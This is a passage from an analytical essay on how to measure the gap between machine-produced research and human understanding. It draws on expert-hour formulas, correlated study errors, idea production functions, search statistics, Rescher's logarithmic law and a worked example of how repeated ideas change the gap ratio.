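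K captures some of the digestion that a count of theorems misses. For purely logical knowledge, k is 1 and K equals h, so a shorter proof of the same theorem scores higher. If mathematicians condensed the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof into 200 pages, K would rise without any new theorem.

K is much less suitable for a gap ratio. It measures how efficient an explanation is, so scores for different explanations don't add up to an amount of knowledge. Splitting the lamp's 1,000 hours into two sets of 500 gives K = 500/520 = 0.96 for each set, which add up to 1.92 for the same rule. K also stays the same whether a thousand people follow an explanation or nobody does, so it doesn't measure C.

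The shortest explanation is not always the easiest to understand. A good textbook may spend ten pages on a theorem that an expert can prove in five lines. Chaitin also shows that infinitely many mathematical truths have no explanation shorter than themselves. If understanding were only compression, nobody could ever understand them.

### Counting people and hours

A more direct method is to count the results that people can explain. Tao suggests that a result should not be published unless its authors can convincingly show they could give a clear, correct, expert-level talk on it. Heidari and Mohseni point out that examinations, job talks and replies to reviewers already test this. A good examiner would also change the question, for example by asking which step fails without a certain assumption. Someone who had only memorised the proof would probably struggle, while someone who understood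 it could often work out the answer.

Counting the people who understand a result requires a rule for results that everyone has forgotten. In Bird's example, Dr N. publishes a discovery in a small scientific field, and within a few years everyone who read the paper has died or forgotten it. Bird still considers the discovery progress because the scientific community holds it in its literature. Dellsén, in *Scientific Progress: By-Whom or For-Whom?*, argues that progress depends on whether a result is available to the people who might use it, including doctors, teachers and policymakers. If making something available were enough for people to understand it, a company could close the comprehension gap by uploading its files. Dr N.'s paper is available in a stronger sense than 17 million lines of code, because a specialist could probably follow it in a few days.

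The effort needed to understand a result therefore matters, and expert hours can measure it:

C = (E × t) / w

E is the number of experts, t is the hours each can spend on digestion in a year, and w is the total hours needed to bring one result to the chosen standard. Suppose 200 experts have 100 hours each, or 20,000 hours in total. If one person needs 150 hours to work out a result and write an explanation, and four others need 10 hours each to learn it, then w = 190 and C, the number of results the experts can digest in a year, is about 105. If machines produce 1,000 results a year, G, the ratio of results produced to C, is 9.5. If better tools halved the first person's time, w would fall to 115 and G to about 5.8.

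The evidence on whether AI reduces these hours is mixed. Collas thinks a doctoral student can now test an intuition in an afternoon instead of months. Heidari and Mohseni cite an experiment in which people learned a new programming library. Those with AI help saved no significant time, and they later understood the library's concepts less well and were worse at finding errors. Both accounts may be right, because a student who uses AI to test ideas may learn more than one who asks it for answers.

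Hours work better as an input to C than as a measure of understanding, because an hour spent confused counts the same as one that produces insight. If a field reported only hours, it would look better informed whenever its papers became harder to read, since people would spend longer reading them.

Collas's objection applies to any sum over individuals. He argues that a count of people who have understood an idea measures how often someone has passed it on, and that a community's understanding of the idea is not the sum of its members' understanding. If three mathematicians each understand a different part of a three-part proof, the total is three parts understood. If all three understand only the opening part, the total is the same, but none of them can explain the rest. Even in the first case, perhaps none of them sees how the parts fit together.

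A count could partly meet this objection by including only results the group can explain in full, including how the parts connect. Heidari and Mohseni accept understanding distributed across a group in this way, provided the community as a whole can check and contest the result. Collas would still object, because for him understanding includes judging which questions to ask and which definitions to make. A count of explained results would miss that judgement, and nobody has proposed a convincing unit for it.

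### Whether people have to do the understanding

Many people would reply that reliable results are enough. If AI could cure a disease years sooner, a rule that people must understand each step would cause deaths. Scientists already depend on work they can't reproduce, and few physicists could derive everything their instruments rely on. Someone who spends a year working out why a treatment succeeds might have found another treatment in that time.

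Heidari and Mohseni accept much of this. They would let doctors use a treatment that had passed clinical trials while researchers worked out why it worked, and would sometimes waive the requirement of understanding in emergencies. But they distinguish relying on a colleague from relying on a machine whose output nobody understands, because others can question the colleague. Their example is the four-colour theorem, whose proof included a computer check of more cases than any person could survey. Mathematicians came to accept the proof partly because people had designed the overall strategy and understood the program that did the checking.

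Heidari and Mohseni give good reasons for some people to understand the findings society depends on, since someone has to notice when those findings fail. Their argument doesn't show that human understanding must keep pace with output. They themselves would begin with findings whose failure would be costly, and a field could do this well with a gap ratio of 100.

Others think machines may themselves understand their results. Dellsén's definition gives this view some support, because he treats grasping as roughly an ability to explain or predict, including in changed circumstances. A system that answered an examiner's unfamiliar questions about its proof would show much of that ability. Some people would insist that understanding also requires consciousness, but they would then need another name for the ability the examiner tested. Collas explicitly leaves the question open. Heidari and Mohseni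 reply that machine understanding, even if real, would not help people contest decisions or govern their own world.

These positions lead to very different gap ratios. Suppose machines produce 400 results a year that pass a proof checker, and can explain 300 of them to an examiner's satisfaction. Experts have heard of 100 and have good grounds to believe them, but can explain only 20. Two of the 400 results enter the standard theory.

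| What counts as taking in a result | C | G |
|---|---|---|
| It is reliable and ready to use | 400 | 1 |
| A machine can explain it | 300 | 1.3 |
| Experts know that it is true | 100 | 4 |
| Experts can explain it | 20 | 20 |
| It has entered the standard theory | 2 | 200 |

Both sides of the 1.3 comparison include machines, so it doesn't measure a gap between machines and people. Someone who believes that machines understand can accept that figure and still worry about the 20.

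On Laudan's account, the figure depends on how many problems the field decides the 400 results solve. If the field counts 40 problems and accepts solutions to 10 of them, G = 4. Niiniluoto's account gives a difference between scores instead of a ratio of yearly flows. If the best machine theory scores 0.8 for truthlikeness and the theory that scientists accept scores 0.6, the gap is 0.2. Scientists could close it in a day by accepting the better theory, even if they needed years to learn how to use it.

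The figure of 20 would be hard to get for a real field, because papers don't usually state whether anyone understands the result. Heidari and Mohseni propose that every paper reporting an AI-found result state whether any human can explain why it holds. Authors would be tempted to say yes, but a colleague could test the claim by inviting them to give a talk on the result.

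## Diminishing returns to more machine research

A company can raise machine output by running more agents, but each additional agent usually adds less knowledge than the one before, for several reasons. Studies can contain the same errors, agents can repeat each other's work, the best result can improve slowly even when a search gets much bigger, and knowledge may grow more slowly than the information it comes from. Each reason has its own formula. For a thousandfold increase in effort, the formulas give gains from about twofold to a few hundredfold.

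### Studies that share their errors

Suppose 1,000 agents each estimate how much a drug lowers blood pressure. If their errors are unrelated, averaging the estimates removes most of the error. But agents that run on the same language model and analyse the same dataset will make some of the same mistakes, and averaging does not remove mistakes they all share.

The correlation ρ measures how far the errors overlap, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If the error of a single study has variance σ² (its average squared size), the average of n studies has an error variance of σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n. The average of m independent studies has a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of studies:

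n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

At ρ = 0.05, 1,000 studies carry the weight of 1,000/50.95, or about 20 independent ones.

| Studies of one question | Effective number at ρ = 0.05 | Effective number at ρ = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 5.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 20.0 | 5.0 |

The effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ. A funder who already has 1,000 agents on the question would gain almost nothing from 1,000 more, since the effective number would rise only from 19.6 to 19.8. Moving half of the original agents to a second model whose errors are unrelated to those of the first would raise the effective number to about 39.

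Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, build this limit into a model of a research field. The work comes from the University of Chicago. They split the field's average squared error on a question into three parts:

MSE = B² + σ²ρ + σ²(1 − ρ)/n

The mean squared error of an average of n studies is B² + ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n, where B is the bias all the studies share, σ² is the variance of each study's estimate and ρ is the correlation between estimates. Only the last term shrinks as n grows. With σ = 1, ρ = 0.2 and B = 0.3, the error is 1.09 after one study, 0.37 after ten and 0.29 after a thousand. More machine studies can't reduce it below 0.29.

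Some of the shared bias comes from blind spots in the data and methods the studies share, and the rest from missing null results (findings of no effect). Suppose a treatment does nothing, so that half of the estimates fall below zero by chance, and 85 percent of those are never published. The published average will then settle at 0.59σ, and more studies filtered the same way will only make the false effect look more certain. Estimates of large effects are distorted much less because few of them fall below zero. If the true effect is 3σ, the distortion is 0.004σ.

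In the model, using more AI adds studies but also raises ρ, widens the blind spots and leaves more null results unpublished. Net knowledge, defined as 1 minus the average error, therefore peaks when people and machines share the work. At full automation it is 0.56, or 0.76 if the field publishes all its null results. The best share of AI is lower in mature fields, which already have many studies and gain little from more.

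Bao and colleagues call their model a conceptual illustration and did not fit its numbers to data. Its peak follows from the assumption that AI makes all three problems worse, so the model can't be evidence that AI does. Their survey offers some evidence on one of the three problems. They gave 26 language models the puzzles behind recent papers and asked for hypotheses. In only 0.8 percent of the papers had the researchers proposed that an expected effect was absent, and every language model proposed this even less often. But hypotheses from reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were as varied as the researchers' own, so there is reason to doubt that ρ must be high.

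Nobody has measured ρ for machine studies in general. The formula applies only to repeated studies of one question, so it does not cover a thousand agents working on a thousand different questions, although a shared blind spot could still bias every answer. A laboratory could fix the problem of missing null results by having its agents publish everything they find, since an agent has no career to protect.

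### Agents that repeat each other's work

*Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes a run in which four agents worked on a software library and shared their notes. Two of them independently chose the same next step. One agent later recorded the overlap as duplication, while the other filed its result as an independent confirmation. The second agent then posted a note to claim its next direction, but the first agent chose the same one. The pair built two features twice within 13 minutes, and neither second version improved the best score.

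Economists allow for such waste in the idea production function. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, give the standard version, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

A is the level of technology, so the left side is its growth rate. I is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how much harder progress becomes as technology advances, and λ measures how strongly progress responds to effort at a given moment. If A stays the same, multiplying effort by 1,000 multiplies the flow of new ideas by 1,000^λ.

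| λ | Ideas from 1,000 times the effort | Effort needed for twice the ideas |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 times | 2 times |
| 0.75 | 178 times | 2.5 times |
| 0.4 | 16 times | 5.7 times |
| 0.2 | 4 times | 32 times |

The answer depends almost entirely on λ, which economists know very poorly. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined many earlier estimates and got an average of about 0.2, with signs of publication bias. The estimates listed in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) range from 0.10 to 0.85. At those extremes, a thousand times the effort would yield 2 or 355 times as many ideas. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, use λ = 1 as their baseline and 0.75 as a check. They note that there is no consensus, and that one economist has considered values above 1, which would mean that researchers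 help each other more than they get in each other's way.

Erdil and colleagues explain why better statistics won't settle the matter. Often the data cannot even rule out λ = 0, which would mean that research effort makes no difference. The problem is probably how effort is measured. A study of progress in computer chess could count the people working on the leading programs or everyone in the world working on game-playing software, and in a young field these numbers grow at very different rates. Spending is no easier to use, because a sudden rise in research budgets partly raises prices.

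The estimates also come from decades in which effort grew gradually. Bloom and colleagues expect more duplication when effort doubles within a year, and a surge of agents is closer to that case. But agents can read each other's results within seconds, which human laboratories never could. Either way, λ already accounts for duplication, so also deducting repeats, such as those in the batch of 4,000 research ideas that contained only 200 distinct ones, would count it twice.

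#### What happens when people add agents

A few experiments have directly measured the returns to adding agents. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) gave agent teams of different sizes six hours to rebuild large programs from scratch without internet access. The agents claimed their own tasks and sent each other messages. The score was the share of automated tests that the finished program passed.

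| Agents | Average over five programs | Pandoc (a document converter) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.3% | 33.9% |
| 8 | 20.7% | – |
| 32 | 26.5% | – |
| 128 | 28.8% | 50.9% |
| 1,024 | – | 55.1% |

On pandoc, the first 127 extra agents added 17 percentage points and the next 896 added four, so each agent in the first group contributed about 29 times as much, on average, as one in the second. If tests passed can stand in for ideas, λ = ln(55.06/33.89)/ln(1,024), or about 0.07. That probably understates the true value, since the score is capped at 100 percent and the remaining tests are likely to be the hardest. Rebuilding a known program also differs from discovering something. The larger teams did save time. On pandoc, 128 agents had passed 30 percent of the tests at the half-hour check, while eight agents first reached that level at the 90-minute check.

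*Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that the developers of Claude Opus 5.5 tested teams of one to a hundred agents on 24-hour tasks and found that scores rose with team size, but with diminishing returns. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four parallel agents beat a single agent by 21 percent on one task and matched it on another.

Some of this loss comes from how people organise the agents. Progress in the four-agent experiment slowed as the agents' working sessions grew longer, and on one task a team whose agents periodically discarded their sessions finished 15 percent ahead of the parallel agents. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) compares ways of coordinating agents that speed up programs for graphics chips, among other tasks. Agents that shared results and had specialised roles produced programs that ran 1.9 to 27.5 percent faster than those of agents working alone. In all seven comparisons,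 agents that shared results without having roles did worse than agents that did both. If organisation affects results this much, λ depends partly on the team and is not a fixed property of research.

#### A ceiling on useful effort

With any λ above zero, the production function implies that research can go arbitrarily fast if enough researchers are added. Trammell (2026) considers this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, using the example of a robot factory that wants to double its productivity. No number of engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they have to find an improvement, install it and test it before they can start on the next one.

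Trammell therefore proposes that useful effort is the smaller of the effort available and the effort that existing tools can divide up, coordinate and recombine. If those tools can handle 10,000 agents, the next 990,000 add nothing until someone improves the tools. More chips don't remove the problem, because some steps in a training run must wait for earlier ones. Trammell writes that hardly anyone has studied how fast this limit rises, and suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time.

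### Ideas that get harder to find

Crowding would slow research even if ideas never ran out. The exponent β describes depletion, the tendency of each advance to make the next one harder. Bloom and colleagues study depletion by dividing a technology's growth rate by the number of researchers working on it, a ratio they call research productivity.

Between the 1930s and the 2000s, research effort in the United States rose 23-fold and research productivity fell 41-fold. The rise in effort accounts for a factor of 23 in that fall, and slower growth accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8. The best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years. Keeping up that pace took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971, or 8 or 26 times as much under other reasonable rules about whose spending to count. Productivity also fell by about 5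 percent a year in research on seed yields, and it fell in more than 85 percent of the firms sampled.

Some of the 41-fold drop may come from crowding among researchers rather than depletion of ideas. If λ, the exponent on research effort, is 0.75, a 23-fold rise in effort counts as only a 10.5-fold rise, and research productivity falls about 19-fold. If λ is 0.2, it falls about threefold. Productivity falls under every positive value of λ, but the size of the fall is much less certain.

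These results depend on an unusual unit. Bloom and colleagues count an idea as something that raises productivity by a fixed percentage, and they admit that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. A chip designer could count transistors instead. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies the transistors on a chip by about 3 million. Research effort rose only 18-fold over that period, so each researcher's yearly contribution fell 18-fold when measured as percentage growth but rose more than 100,000-fold when measured in transistors.

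Percentages are the right unit for forecasting economic growth, which Bloom and colleagues wanted to explain, but an odd one for counting theorems. A mathematician in 2026 can have as good a year as one in 1926 without proving a thousand times as many theorems.

### Searching for the best result

Often only the best result matters. A company that screens a million molecules may develop just one of them, so the value of a larger search depends on how much it improves the best result. The economist Samuel Kortum modelled research as a search of this kind in 1997, and Charles Jones later applied the approach to combinations of existing ideas.

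The answer depends on the tail of the distribution, which describes how quickly very good results become rare. With an exponential tail, the chance that a draw is better than x is e^(−x). The best of n draws lies roughly where one such result is expected, at n × e^(−x) = 1, which gives x = ln n. With a Pareto tail of exponent 2, the chance is 1/x², and the same reasoning gives x = √n. These are only rough guides. The exact average is about 0.6 higher in the exponential case and about 77 percent higher in the Pareto case:

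| Number of draws | Expected best, exponential tail | Expected best, Pareto tail |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 56 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.4 | 1,772 |
| Improvement | 1.9 times | 32 times |

Searching a thousand times as much roughly doubles the best result in the first case and improves it 32-fold in the second. Even a large sample may not show which case applies, because the two differ most in very rare results, and the sample contains only a few of those.

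The unit matters here too, because the logarithm of a quantity with a Pareto tail has an exponential tail. Suppose the sales of new drugs, as multiples of some minimum, follow the Pareto column. The best of a million drugs then sells 32 times as much as the best of a thousand. If an analyst instead measures success by the number of doublings above the minimum, the best of a million scores only about twice as high as the best of a thousand.

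Jones's work on combinations shows how results can keep improving even when their distribution has a thin tail. If each ingredient is either in or out, 10 ingredients make 1,024 possible recipes and 20 make 1,048,576. Even with an exponential tail, the best recipe from 20 ingredients is about twice as good as the best from 10. Steady growth in ingredients can therefore produce steady growth in results, if someone can search all the recipes. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025), in *AI in Science*, see such searches as AI's main promise for science, but they also divide research into four stages (questions, ideas, designs and tests) and warn that a bottleneck in any of them can hold back the rest.

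A large search is also useless to someone who can't recognise the best idea it produces. Bao and colleagues compared language models' ratings of hypotheses with scientists' ratings and found no correlation above 0.35. If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve and a judge's scores have a correlation of 0.35 with true quality, the top-scoring idea out of a million would be, on average, 0.35 × 4.86 = 1.7 standard deviations better than a typical idea. A perfect judge choosing from only 15 ideas would do slightly better.

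The scientists' ratings are an imperfect guide to quality, so 0.35 may underrate the models. But the calculation explains why large searches have worked so well in mathematics, where a proof checker can judge almost perfectly whether a proof is correct. A biologist with a million hypotheses has no comparably reliable way to check them.

### Rescher's logarithm

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher proposed a general law of diminishing returns, in which knowledge is proportional to the logarithm of information:

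K = c × log I

Rescher's formula is K = c log I, where K is knowledge, I is the amount of information and c is a constant. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nicholas Rescher* gives the main consequence, that knowledge grows only linearly when information grows exponentially. If a field's literature grows tenfold every 50 years, its knowledge rises by the same amount every 50 years.

Under the formula K = c log I, doubling knowledge requires squaring the information, since 2 log I = log(I²). With c = 1 and logarithms to base 10, a field with 10,000 papers has K = 4. It would need 100 million papers to reach K = 8, and quadrupling to 40,000 papers would raise K only to 4.6. A review of Rescher's book *Epistemetrics* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* states instead that doubling knowledge requires four times as much information, which would be correct if knowledge grew as the square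 root of information.

Under this law, the amount of research needed to double K depends on the unit. If each paper has ten pages, the same field has 100,000 pages and K = 5. Doubling K to 10 requires 10 billion pages, or a billion papers, which is ten times as many as before. Ten times as much information always adds 1 to K in either unit, so differences in K stay the same when the unit changes, but ratios of K values, such as a gap ratio, do not.

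Wagner-Döbler (2001), in *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, tested Rescher's law on nineteenth-century mathematics and physics, measuring investment by the number of researchers and return by the number of first-rate contributors. The data supported the law except in the early phase of each discipline, where a square root fitted better. As Rescher predicted, growth was slower at higher levels of quality. However, the return on extra researchers fluctuated a great deal, which Wagner-Döbler takes as a sign that science advances in cycles.

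The same study found constant or increasing returns in mathematics when output was measured in new formulas, theorems and axioms. Whether nineteenth-century mathematicians became less productive therefore depends on the unit. The count of first-rate contributors may also be misleading, because historians may remember only a limited number of names from any period, however many people deserved it.

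The reviewer of *Epistemetrics* makes the more basic complaint that Rescher keeps changing what he means by knowledge. In one place he means informative truth that improves understanding, elsewhere information organised into a system, and in other places simply high-quality information. A law that holds for one of these may not hold for the others. Rescher also expects new data to make theories more complex, but the reviewer replies that a new concept can remove old complications, and gives electromagnetic theory as one example. If the reviewer is right, a single paper can sometimes improve understanding more than the previous thousand did, which a smooth logarithmic law does not allow.

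The law is best treated as a rough description of how slowly first-rate work grew in some past fields. It is too loosely defined to predict how much the next million machine papers will add.

### Why returns may hold up

All of these formulas describe what happens when people do more of the same thing. They don't account for a better model, which can get better results from the same number of draws. In the search with an exponential tail, the best of 1,000 draws was 7.5. A model whose average draw is twice as good would reach 15 with the same 1,000 draws, slightly more than the old model could expect from a million.

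Much of the mathematics of 2026 seems to fit this pattern. AI systems proved the Riemann hypothesis and settled 90 of the problems that AI systems had ranked among the 500 most important. If machines were only solving easy leftover problems, the famous ones should have been solved last. *Avalon-M1* adds OpenAI's resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once. OpenAI never tried the problem with a single agent, so nobody knows whether a hundred would have been enough.

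These successes are good evidence that progress hasn't stalled, but weaker evidence against diminishing returns to a fixed model, because new models and larger teams arrived at the same time. How hard a problem is for people may also be a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine, so problems among the hardest for people may have been among the easiest for the machine.

Trammell gives further reasons for optimism about agents. New agents can start with everything existing ones know, and they can pass on code and experiment records without years of training. Agents now think too much alike, and a hundred Einsteins might have made slower progress in quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. But developers can alter a neural network far more easily than a human brain, so future teams of agents could be more varied than human ones. If tools for coordinating agents improve as fast as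 the number of agents grows, the ceiling on useful effort never limits their research.

The history of computer science supports both sides. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, analysed 7.2 million papers and counted a noun in an abstract as an idea once at least ten papers a year had used it for two years running. They tracked the number of ideas in use after AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that began the deep learning boom, and after the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. Each breakthrough raised the number of ideas the field could sustain, but a decline followed, which was modest after AlexNet and severe after the Transformer.

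Lu and colleagues attribute the fall to crowding, because more than half of the researchers who changed topic moved into AI, leaving fewer people to develop unfashionable ideas that might lead to the next breakthrough. They found the same cycle in structural biology after a new form of electron microscopy and after AlphaFold. The rise and fall are clear in their data, but the explanation is less certain, since a field may also drop nouns because it has settled on standard terms. They consider the data since 2022 too limited for a firm conclusion about language models.

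If the pattern holds, stronger models would keep producing new ideas to explore, and each new set would be exhausted faster than the last. Total returns could then stay high as long as breakthroughs keep coming, even though returns to each generation of models fall quickly.

### The supply of good problems

Terence Tao has warned that mathematics is using up its good open problems. This is a separate issue from difficulty, because a problem that no current system can solve can still be open next year, while solving a problem permanently removes it from the supply.

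The number of open problems in a field grows as people pose new ones and shrinks as people or machines solve them. Suppose a field has 500 good open problems, its members pose 20 more each year, and machines solve 90. The list shrinks by 70 a year and runs out in about seven years. Machines can then solve only 20 problems a year, however many agents a company runs. If they had solved 900 a year from the start, the list would have run out in about seven months, and they would then have been limited to the same 20 a year.

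Solutions can also create new problems. Rescher thought the returns to science diminish, but he also held that every answered question raises at least one new question, so science never ends. In the example, the list would stop shrinking if each solution led to 0.78 new problems on average (0.78 × 90 = 70), and it would grow at Rescher's rate of at least one.

However, the new problems would have to be as good as the old ones, which is hard to guarantee. The conjectures that machines settled in 2026 had often guided a subject for decades. Follow-up results to the Jacobian counterexample appeared within a week, but a quick follow-up usually answers a smaller question than the original did.

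Machines could help add new problems to the list, but Tang and Yang found that machine ideas seldom contain new questions. If people have to pose most of the good problems, the supply will depend on how fast they understand the answers to earlier ones, because a mathematician who hasn't understood a proof is unlikely to see what to ask next.

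## How the gap changes with the unit: a worked comparison

An invented field shows how far the gap ratio can move when only the unit changes. Machines in this field write 100,000 papers a year, and its experts read 10,000 of those, picked at random. Measured in papers, the gap ratio G is 100,000/10,000 = 10.

Suppose the papers contain 5,000 distinct ideas, each appearing in exactly 20 papers. The experts miss an idea only if they skip all 20 papers that contain it. They skip any one paper with probability 0.9, so they miss the idea with probability 0.9^20, or about 12 percent. They therefore encounter about 88 percent of the ideas, or about 4,390, so G measured in ideas is 5,000/4,390, or about 1.1.

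### Even and uneven repetition

If the 100,000 papers still contain 5,000 ideas, but 4,000 ideas appear in one paper each and 1,000 appear in 96 papers each, the average is still 20 papers per idea. The experts meet practically all of the 1,000 common ideas but only a tenth of the 4,000 rare ones. They therefore meet about 1,400 ideas, or 28 percent, and G is about 3.6.

The gap widens because each extra paper on a common idea adds little to the experts' chance of meeting it. The first paper gives them a 10 percent chance. The second adds 9 percentage points, the twentieth adds 1.4, and the ninety-sixth adds almost nothing. For a given average number of papers per idea, the gap is therefore smallest when every idea is repeated equally often. It can be almost as large as the gap in papers when nearly all the papers are on one idea.

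| How the 5,000 ideas are spread over 100,000 papers | Ideas met | Gap in ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Every idea in 20 papers | 4,390 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 ideas in 96 papers each, 4,000 in one each | 1,400 | 3.6 |
| One idea in 95,001 papers, 4,999 in one each | 501 | 10 |

The experts could easily misjudge which situation they are in. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026) describes how ecologists estimate the chance that the next animal they catch will belong to a species they haven't seen. They divide the number of species seen exactly once by the number of animals caught. With even repetition, the experts would have met about 1,350 ideas exactly once in their 10,000 papers, so the next paper would have a 13.5 percent chance of containing a new idea. With the 1,000 common and 4,000 rare ideas, the chance would be only 4 percent. The experts who have missed 72 percent of the ideas would therefore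 find new ideas less often than those who have missed 12 percent, and might well feel better informed.

Real batches of ideas can be very uneven. Kornish and Ulrich also collected 311 student ideas for classroom technology. When two ideas counted as identical if at least half the raters said so, 25 percent of the ideas matched no other, while 71 percent belonged to linked groups of six or more. When the threshold was raised to 70 percent of raters, 68 percent of the ideas matched no other and only 15 percent were in groups that large. Machine output may be even more uneven. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) report in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* that separate sessions with a language model tend to produce less varied ideas than separate people do.

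### If the best ideas are rare

Suppose 100 of the 5,000 ideas matter much more than the rest. If all 100 are common, the experts meet every one and the gap in important ideas is 1. If all 100 are rare, the experts meet about ten of them and the gap is 10, as it was in papers.

The evidence on whether rare ideas are better is mixed. Kornish and Ulrich found no sign that rare product ideas were better. But *The Matthew effect in empirical data*, a review of how success attracts more success, cites research in which atypical combinations in science were more likely to have a big impact. Both findings may be right, because a rater who likes a product idea is judging something different from a scientist who cites a paper. In machine output, an idea may also be rare because it is a mistake that the model seldom makes. A field could test whether its rare ideas are better by having experts grade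 random samples of rare and common ideas without knowing which are which.

### Errors, selection and digestion

Many of the papers will also be wrong. If 30 percent are sound, machines produce 30,000 sound papers, and the experts' random selection includes 3,000 of them. The gap in sound papers is still a factor of 10, because the error rate reduces both counts by the same proportion.

When the unit is ideas, errors cancel only if all the papers on an idea are right or wrong together. If each paper instead has its own 30 percent chance of being sound, nearly every idea in the evenly repeated case has at least one sound paper. But each paper has only a 3 percent chance of being both sound and read by the experts. They therefore find a sound paper on 1 − 0.97^20 = 46 percent of the ideas, and the gap rises from 1.1 to 2.2.

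Errors also stop cancelling when the experts can choose what to read:

G = 10 × s / s′

The share of all papers that are sound is s, and the share of the papers the experts read that are sound is s′. If the experts read at random, the two shares are equal. If they could recognise every sound paper in advance, s′ would be 1 and G would be 3. If 60 percent of the papers they chose were sound, G would be 5. Bad papers therefore matter much less in a field whose experts can spot them early.

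Software may help with selection. *The Price of Submission* (2026) describes two evaluations, in economics and finance, in which language models could separate stronger papers from weaker ones. Their results differed on whether authors' names and affiliations affected the scores. But selection may also get harder. Achim's theoretical model of peer review in *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) shows that as papers become easier to produce, weaker researchers can imitate stronger ones more easily. Beyond a certain point, the amount of verified knowledge stops rising and may fall, even if editors make the best possible decisions. In the model, this problem disappears if editors can observe quality directly, so a better way of judging papers could matter more than additional reviewers.

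Experts can also read an idea without understanding it. If they understand only one in ten of the ideas they read, they understand about 440 a year if the ideas repeat evenly, and 140 if 1,000 are common and 4,000 are rare. The gaps are then 11 and 36, both wider than the original gap in papers. This rate is plausible because reading 10,000 papers at two hours each takes 20,000 hours, while understanding 440 ideas at the earlier figure of 190 expert-hours each takes about 84,000. *FrontierMath Erdős* notes that the work of understanding AI's solutions to Erdős problems "has only begun".

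Repetition may help digestion, since people often need to see an idea several times before they understand it. If the experts digested every idea they met at least three times and no others, they would digest about 1,600 with even repetition and almost 1,000 with uneven repetition. The gaps would be 3.1 and 5, respectively.

### A discount delays the gap, but slower growth can limit it

Suppose machine output doubles every year while the experts continue to digest 440 ideas. Someone who mistook every paper for a new idea would put the gap at 100,000/440, or about 227. Removing the repeats brings it down to 11. But if each idea continues to appear in 20 papers, the number of ideas also doubles every year, and the gap in ideas reaches 227 after log₂(20), or about 4.3 years. More generally,

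delay = ln D / ln g

where D is the discount for repetition and g is the factor by which output grows each year. The publishing figures that Achim collects imply much longer delays than yearly doubling does:

| Yearly growth in output | Delay from a 20-fold discount |
|---|---|
| 5% (typical of much of the twentieth century) | 61 years |
| 14% (submissions to arXiv, 2025) | 22 years |
| 20% (submissions to Elsevier, 2025) | 16 years |
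| 30% (submissions to Springer Nature, 2025) | 11 years |
| 100% (the invented field) | 4.3 years |

A 20-fold discount would matter for much of a researcher's career at the growth rates publishers now report, but for only a little over four years if output doubled every year.

The long-run result is very different if the discount grows with output. If ideas grow as the 0.75 power of papers (0.75 is the λ of the production function), they still grow exponentially, but double every 16 months instead of every 12. With logarithmic returns, as in Rescher's law, each doubling of papers adds the same number of ideas per year, here about 300.

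| | Now | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers per year | 100,000 | 3.2 million | 102 million |
| Ideas per year, fixed 20-fold discount | 5,000 | 160,000 | 5.1 million |
| Ideas per year, λ = 0.75 | 5,000 | 67,000 | 905,000 |
| Ideas per year, logarithmic returns | 5,000 | 6,500 | 8,000 |

If the experts still digest 440 ideas a year, the gap after ten years is about 11,600 with the fixed discount, 2,060 with λ = 0.75, and 18 with logarithmic returns. In the logarithmic case, people could realistically hold the gap at 11 by digesting about 5 percent more ideas each year, roughly the rate at which the scientific literature grew in the twentieth century.

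Some evidence suggests that the discount grows, including the shrinking share of new ideas in successive batches from Si and colleagues. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes a study of 2,200 college admissions essays in which each additional human essay contributed more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay, even after attempts to make the model's output more varied. *Doom Researching* (2026) reports that the difference widened as the number of essays grew. However, these results come from a fixed model on a fixed task. A field that keeps finding new questions, or gets a better model every few months, may never reach the flat part of the curve.

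### The cost of sorting

With 1,000 common and 4,000 rare ideas, the experts could encounter all 5,000 by reading one paper on each. That is half as much reading as they do now, although somebody would first have to find those 5,000 papers.

Sorting by hand is slow. To avoid comparing every pair of student ideas separately, Kornish and Ulrich gave people lists of about 80 ideas and asked them to group the similar ones. Each list took 30 to 50 minutes, so the 230 completed lists took roughly 150 hours for 1,368 ideas. The invented field has 5 billion pairs of papers. Putting each pair on just one list would require 1.6 million lists and about 500 years of full-time work, compared with about ten years to read 10,000 papers.

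Specialists who already know the field's ideas would be much quicker. If they could recognise a repeat in five minutes, four of them could sort all 100,000 papers in a year. After five years of annual doubling, the job would take 128 people, or the original four would have nine seconds per paper. The workload grows this much even under logarithmic returns, where the number of ideas has risen by only 30 percent, because the sorters have to look at every paper. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) makes the same point about reviewers, whose time per manuscript falls to 1/k of what it was when the number of manuscripts rises k-fold.

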